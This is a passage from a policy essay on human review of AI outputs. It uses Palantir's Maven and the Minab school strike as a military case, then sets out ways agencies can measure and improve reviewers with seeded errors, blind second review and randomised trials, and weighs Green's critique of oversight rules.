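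The Pentagon would rather rely on military law and command. Its best argument is that military law and command apply to every strike, whichever company supplied the software. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take feasible precautions, and a commander who ignores it can face punishment. Commanders also know things about an operation that a developer can't, and they answer to an elected government. But the military mostly investigates itself, often in secret and after people have died. Legal responsibility also doesn't give the commander who orders the strike on the clinic any information beyond what is in the file.

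Military law and command have to be the main checks on choosing targets, because only they govern the analyst who should have looked for patients at the door. Contracts and technical safeguards are better suited to ruling out whole uses, such as installing a model in a drone. They are also more useful when the danger comes from the customer itself, as with domestic surveillance, where a chain of command can efficiently carry out a bad policy.

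### Maven and the school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven uses AI to help staff analyse surveillance data and identify targets, and it reportedly ran Claude at the time. The military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans make the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

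One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

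These explanations could all be true. If a record was out of date and the software repeated it, Palantir could be right that the software worked as designed, and staff could still have trusted the result too much. But each explanation would require a different remedy. If the intelligence was outdated, the military needs newer evidence before it approves a strike. If someone raised a warning and others ignored it, the human check found the problem, and the military needs a rule that stops a strike until somebody resolves the warning. If staff relied too much on AI, they could have found the mistake but didn't look. Palantir has an interest in defending its product, and unnamed officials may have an interest in blaming software instead of colleagues.

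In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, 2026). The second remark weakens the first as evidence. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so Amodei was presumably describing how the process is supposed to work, not what happened in this strike. Even if a human did make the final decision, that wouldn't show that anyone had checked whether the building was a school.

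### What 1,000 targets a day reveals about review time

Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means an average of one every 86 seconds. That average measures only the rate of strikes, and people could have spent longer reviewing each target. Ten teams working in parallel around the clock could spend more than 14 minutes on each one, and 100 teams could spend nearly two and a half hours. Staff may also have examined many of the targets months before the war.

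The calculation is more useful for finding bottlenecks. Checking 1,000 targets for twenty minutes each would take about 333 hours, or 14 people working for the full 24 hours, which a large military could easily provide. But a single commander who had to approve every target individually that day would have had at most 86 seconds for each, even without sleep. The military could avoid this by spreading approvals across many commanders or approving targets in advance, though early approvals can go out of date.

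To learn how much review took place, an investigator would need several kinds of record for each target:

- when staff or software first proposed it, and which version of the model was involved;
- what the model received and produced;
- which images and reports each reviewer opened, for how long, and how old the evidence was;
- who approved the target, when, and how many others that person approved in the same hour;
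- any warning or request for more information, and who dismissed it.

The investigator would need more than the time between proposal and approval, because a file can sit unread for six hours before someone approves it in ten seconds. The investigator would also need the proposals that staff rejected. If reviewers considered 1,400 targets and rejected 400, they were at least making choices, although they may have rejected the wrong ones.

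Most of these records, if they exist, would be in the military's own systems or in software that Palantir supplied. Many of them would be classified, but an inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances could examine them and publish the review times without revealing the targets.

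## How can an agency test and improve its human review?

Suppose a model writes 10,000 case summaries in a year and 500 of them contain an error. Reviewers fix 300 of the faulty summaries, or 60%. They also introduce errors into 3% of the 9,500 correct ones, for example by changing a date that was right, which adds 285 errors. The office ends up with 485 faulty summaries, only 15 fewer than if nobody had reviewed them. At three minutes per summary, the reviews took 500 hours, or about 33 hours for each net error removed.

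With a better model, the same reviewers could do harm. If only 200 of the 10,000 summaries contained an error, they would fix 120 and spoil 294, leaving 374 errors instead of 200. Review reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × share of errors fixed > (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs spoiled.

With these reviewers, review helps only if the model gets more than about 4.8% of its summaries wrong. Reviewers might change fewer summaries as the model improved, but people also tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

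### What to measure

An agency needs four figures to know whether its review helps:

- errors caught = faulty outputs that reviewers fix ÷ all faulty outputs (60% in the example);
- correct outputs spoiled = correct outputs that reviewers make wrong ÷ all correct outputs (3%);
- accuracy of overrides = overrides that fix an error ÷ all overrides (300 of 585, or 51%);
- time per item, including the time spent looking things up and rewriting.

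The share of errors caught is misleading by itself because it leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. Suppose an office has 10,000 summaries, 500 of which contain an error. A training course raises the share of errors caught from 60% to 80%, but reviewers now introduce errors into 10% of the correct summaries. The office ends up with 100 errors that reviewers missed and 950 that they introduced, more than twice the total before the course.

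Psychologists analyse such judgments with signal detection theory. As Chen and colleagues explain in their study of AI judges, the theory separates how different flawed and sound work look to the reviewer from where the reviewer draws the line between them. The standard measure of how different they look is d′ = z(errors caught) − z(correct outputs spoiled), where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Here d′ is 2.13 before the course and 2.12 after it. The reviewers have become more suspicious but no better at telling good summaries from bad ones.

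Counting every error equally can also mislead, because a wrong refusal does far more harm than a misspelt hospital name. The office should separately count errors that would change a decision.

Agencies often leave checking time out of their productivity figures. *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, by Karl Hopkins, a UK public sector practitioner, gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but adds fifteen minutes of checking by an experienced colleague.

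### Seeded errors

In ordinary work, nobody knows which summaries are wrong, so nobody can work out what share of the errors reviewers catch. A seeded error is a known mistake that someone has placed among real outputs for this purpose. An office could run the test like this:

1. Two officials check some summaries thoroughly against the files.
2. They put a mistake in some of them, such as a wrong date or a missing surgeon's note, and leave the others correct to measure how many the reviewers spoil.
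3. They add both to the normal queue without telling the reviewers which they are.
4. They withdraw each one after the review, so that no seeded error affects a real claim.
5. They record the time taken and the result, by type of error and how serious it was.

If reviewers find 60 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 10 points, so the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Halving the margin takes 400 errors. If a second office finds 70 of 100, it may be no better at finding them, because the margin on the difference between the two offices is about 13 points. With ten errors per person, the margin is about 30 points, which is too wide to rank individual reviewers or discipline anyone. The formula assumes that the results are independent, so the real margin is wider if only a few people did the reviewing.

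Researchers have recently used seeded errors mostly to test AI reviewers of scientific papers, but agencies can learn from these tests when testing human reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. A test that only inserts mistakes, such as wrong dates, would therefore probably make an office's review look better than it is.

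Invented mistakes may also be easier to spot than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every AI review system tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had written into papers. An office can reduce this problem by building its tests from mistakes its own model has made.

The difficulty of the planted errors also matters. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its planted errors by subtlety. The three strongest systems it tested caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed nearly all errors, even blatant ones. An office that reports one overall detection rate could raise it by planting easier errors.

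The timing of seeded errors can also distort the test's result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect that was hard to see. Right after a visible failure, they resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an office should spread seeded errors over months, because reviewers who have just found one may look harder at the next few items. People who missed a defect were often highly confident, so asking reviewers whether they would notice a mistake can't replace the test.

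Tests should also give reviewers only as much time as they get in normal work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI reviewer check company briefs for planted errors while limiting how many figures it could look up. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People's results may differ, but an office could give its own reviewers two, five or ten minutes per item to estimate how many errors they miss under a tighter time limit.

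An agency needs to test its human review after launch as well as at launch. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people relied more over time on tools that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure to such tools.

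### Blind second review

Seeded errors cover only the mistakes someone thought to plant. To find others, a second official can decide a random sample of cases from the original files, without seeing the model's output or the first decision.

A re-check of this kind in Los Angeles found serious errors in reviews that people had done without AI. A court can issue a "default judgment" for a creditor when the person being sued over a debt doesn't respond. Court attorneys in Los Angeles handle as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year, and spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three students separately spent about 14 minutes each on every case, and the researchers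 took the majority view.

In 4% of the cases, they found a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10%, the court should have awarded less. Complaints would have revealed few of these mistakes, because only 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond.

The second reviewer misses errors too, but the agency can use the overlap between the two reviewers' findings to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. If they miss errors independently, the total is about 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75. They have found 70 between them, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same kind of error, as Litvak's systems did with deleted information.

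### Comparing staff with and without the tool

An agency also needs to know whether its staff make better decisions with the tool than without it. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. The 31 randomly assigned to work alone got 49% right. The others saw a suggestion with each question, and the researchers set how often the suggestions were correct.

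Caseworkers whose chatbot suggestions were 53–73% accurate answered 57% of questions correctly, and those whose suggestions were 96–100% accurate answered 76% correctly. Even the less accurate chatbots helped on average. But on questions for which the researchers had wrong suggestions, caseworkers got 38% right without a suggestion and about 19% right when they saw a wrong one. Their impression of the chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its true accuracy, and they took about as long per question with suggestions as without.

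If the trial had not included a group that worked alone, an agency might have seen caseworkers copying wrong answers and dropped a tool that helped them overall. The trial doesn't show how well officials would do on real applications, where they can look up the rules and the facts are less tidy.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) describes several ways an agency can randomise. It can give the tool to some people and not others, switch each person between working with and without it, or assign the tool case by case. With few staff, switching is usually best. Colorado's unemployment office did this because its eight adjudicators differed so much that comparing two groups of four would have shown little. Having everyone decide each case alone and then again with the tool is weaker, because a second look alone can improve a decision.

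Results from elsewhere can't replace an agency's own trial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and who is held accountable.

### Which changes to the review work

Once an office can measure its human review, it can try to improve that review. Researchers have studied several changes, but almost never with officials reviewing a current frontier model's output.

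| Change | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Laboratory experiments, mostly with older prediction tools | The reviewer does much of the work the tool was supposed to save |
| Links to source passages | A trial with 66 law students and GPT-4.1 | A link can make a wrong claim look proven |
| Explanations of the AI's answer | Laboratory experiments, mostly with older prediction tools | More trust in wrong answers |
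| Equal effort to accept and reject | An experiment with online workers | Extra time on every correct output |
| Training | Older studies of automation; doctors using GPT-4o, with no untrained group | Staff time |
| Choosing reviewers by tested skill | Indirect, from online workers and caseworkers | Enough testing to measure skill |
| Rotating reviewers | Indirect, from testers of a coding agent who did worse as requests accumulated | Handovers and lost familiarity with the cases |
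| Authority to refuse | Field data on probation officers and judges with risk scores | More wrong overrides |

DOCUEVAL, a tool for evaluating documents such as grant proposals, makes reviewers finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's. It then shows the two side by side, with the evidence for each AI judgment. Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) showed that this design is practical to build by demonstrating it on one simulated review of a research paper, but they did not measure whether it made reviewers more accurate.

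Better evidence comes from experiments with simpler tools. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites two in which people used an algorithm better after recording a preliminary decision. Zerilli and colleagues note that people may dislike systems that force them to pay attention, which could tempt managers to switch the feature off.

Seeing a recommendation first can also lower the amount of evidence a reviewer requires. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports this effect in an experiment with 290 people, where experts were as susceptible as novices. Participants made different mistakes but were just as accurate overall, so an office that compared only accuracy would have missed the effect.

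Judging first would use up most of the time saved on a file as long as the knee claim, so it makes more sense for short items or a random sample of long ones.

An office could instead hide the AI's answer when the AI is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who made treatment decisions about hospital patients. Hiding these answers reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall, but clinicians missed real problems more often. A benefits office would have to decide whether that tradeoff is acceptable.

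**Source links.** Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles default judgments that checks each legal requirement and cites the passages it relied on. The model first picks out quotes, and a program confirms that they appear in the file before the model writes its recommendation. This prevents invented quotes, but a genuine quote can still be about the wrong account.

In the trial, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. On average, the assisted students judged a requirement 6% more accurately and 26% faster. They improved most when they had to search many pages for one fact, such as the balance of the debt. They rejected 9 of 11 cases with the most serious defects, compared with 8 of 11 for the unassisted students. They also caught 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much money, compared with 11 of 18 for the unassisted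 students.

That is one of the most encouraging results for human review of a language model, but the students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while court staff get about four minutes. The trial also compared the whole assistant with no assistant, so it doesn't show how much the links contributed. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students that offers a hint. Highlighting the relevant text saved 30% of the time with no measured loss of quality, while an AI summary alone improved neither speed nor quality.

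Officials often ask for an explanation of the AI's answer, and rules requiring "meaningful" oversight tend to encourage this. Green reviews studies in which explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. Spatola cites an analysis by Stanford's institute for AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to check. A link to the page that supports an answer often makes checking easier than doing the task, but several paragraphs about the model's reasoning usually don't.

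Beck and colleagues found that people reject fewer AI suggestions when rejecting takes more work than accepting. An office could require reviewers to write one line and cite a page number whether they accept or reject a suggestion. At 30 seconds per summary, that would add about 83 hours of work across the 10,000 summaries, and reviewers might soon start pasting in the same line every time.

Training reduces some automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, according to the research Green reviews. Telling reviewers how often the tool is wrong may work better than a general course. Zerilli and colleagues report early evidence from simulated trials that judges rely less on a risk score after a warning about its low accuracy. Such a warning can make decisions worse when the tool is good, because people may also reject its correct answers.

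**Choosing reviewers.** Years of service seem to be a poor guide, since experience was only weakly related to accuracy in the trial by Gosciak and colleagues. How well reviewers catch seeded errors is a better basis for choosing them, provided the office has collected enough results per person. Expertise may still help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs, while several studies with strong effects used online workers who had no stake in the task. Claims processors may therefore do better than the laboratory results suggest.

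**Authority to refuse.** Reviewers need the power to override the system so that they can act on the errors they find, although the probation data showed that this power doesn't make their overrides accurate. An agency can test the power instead of just writing it into a manual. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, suggests timing how long it takes to stop the system in a drill, and comparing how often reviewers override the system with how often it is wrong. Managers should also check that rejecting an output doesn't count against an official's speed target.

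Even after a good review, the wrong version of a document can go out. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented cases in an AI draft and removed them, but the uncorrected draft was filed anyway. An office can prevent this by tying each approval to one version and blocking any other version from going out. This costs little and doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance.

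### Green's case against oversight rules

Green thinks better review design can't fix most oversight policies. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents and found that they mostly assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, although most research suggests people can't do so reliably.

By the same argument, a rule that requires human review can help to introduce a faulty tool. If officials worry that a tool is inaccurate or ignores people's circumstances, adding a reviewer seems to deal with the worry, so the agency adopts the tool. But if the reviewer can't correct it, the agency is now using a faulty tool that the public might otherwise have rejected. The rule also gives vendors and senior officials someone to blame for the tool's errors. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed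 the officers' investigation, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time and the officers hadn't chosen to buy it.

Green also criticises a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any decision.

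Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before using it in high-stakes decisions. An agency would first have to show that using the algorithm doesn't violate basic rights, that the algorithm is accurate and fair, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion. It would then test people using the algorithm, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with its own practitioners. The agency could go ahead only if the results showed that the algorithm improved decisions and that reviewers could do what the agency expected of them.

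The agency would publish this evidence, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires similar city council approval for surveillance technology. Federal agencies could use their procedure for publishing draft regulations and responding to comments.

This would fill the main gap in the US rules, because M-25-21 requires agencies to test the AI but not the reviewers. The office in the opening example would have to publish its figures, and 500 hours of work to remove 15 errors would be hard to defend.

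One practical objection is that unaided officials also make many mistakes, as the Los Angeles audit shows, so a strict test for new tools alone could protect a bad existing process. Green's test partly addresses this because an agency must compare the tool with current practice to show an improvement. Another objection is that developers replace frontier models every few months, so the evidence may be out of date by the time a council votes. It would be better for the council to approve repeated tests and a minimum result below which the agency must stop using the tool.

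Green's evidence also comes mostly from risk scores and other older tools. The gains in the Los Angeles trial suggest that some combinations of people and language models work. These gains weaken the prediction that oversight will usually fail, but they support the demand for testing, because nobody could have known the result without the trial.

### Other reasons to keep a reviewer

One reply to Green is that human review has purposes besides catching routine errors. It makes someone accountable, gives people a human to appeal to, and protects them when a case is unlike anything in the model's training data.

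Accountability is a weaker reason for human review than it sounds. An official who approves a summary every three minutes can sign for each one but has little control over whether it is right. The manager who chose the tool and set the pace has more control and could be held accountable without reviewing individual cases. The law offers some separate support for the official's role. Zerilli and colleagues explain that UK officials with a legal power to decide must actually consider the case, so blindly following an algorithm is probably unlawful. That duty calls for real review, which an agency can demonstrate only by testing.

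People need to hear appeals, because a claimant may have to explain something that isn't in the file. But appeals don't require someone to check every output beforehand, and few of the people in the Los Angeles debt cases would probably have appealed. An agency can test how well the right to appeal works by having officials re-decide a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, without being told the original outcome. If many of the refusals turn out to be wrong, the right to appeal isn't protecting people well enough.

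The best reason to keep a reviewer is to handle unfamiliar cases. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County partly made up for a technical fault nobody had told them about, and a test built from past mistakes wouldn't have measured that ability. Suppose a faulty update spoils 2,000 of the office's 10,000 summaries once in ten years, and reviewers notice in time to correct 1,500. That averages 150 corrected errors a year, ten times the 15 they correct in normal operation.

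But an office can notice a fault that large by checking a small random sample. If a fifth of the summaries are wrong, a random sample of 20 will include at least one wrong summary about 99% of the time. Two officials who thoroughly check 20 summaries a week might well report the problem sooner than a whole team that skims all of them.

Sampling doesn't help a veteran whose claim is the only one of its kind, such as one who served in a small exchange programme with its own rules. The office can seed errors in claims like this, and in claims affected by a rule that changed last week. If reviewers catch most of these errors, the office has a good reason to keep the reviewers even when their ordinary results look poor. If they miss most of the errors, the office should identify unusual claims on arrival and give them to an official who works from the file without the summary.
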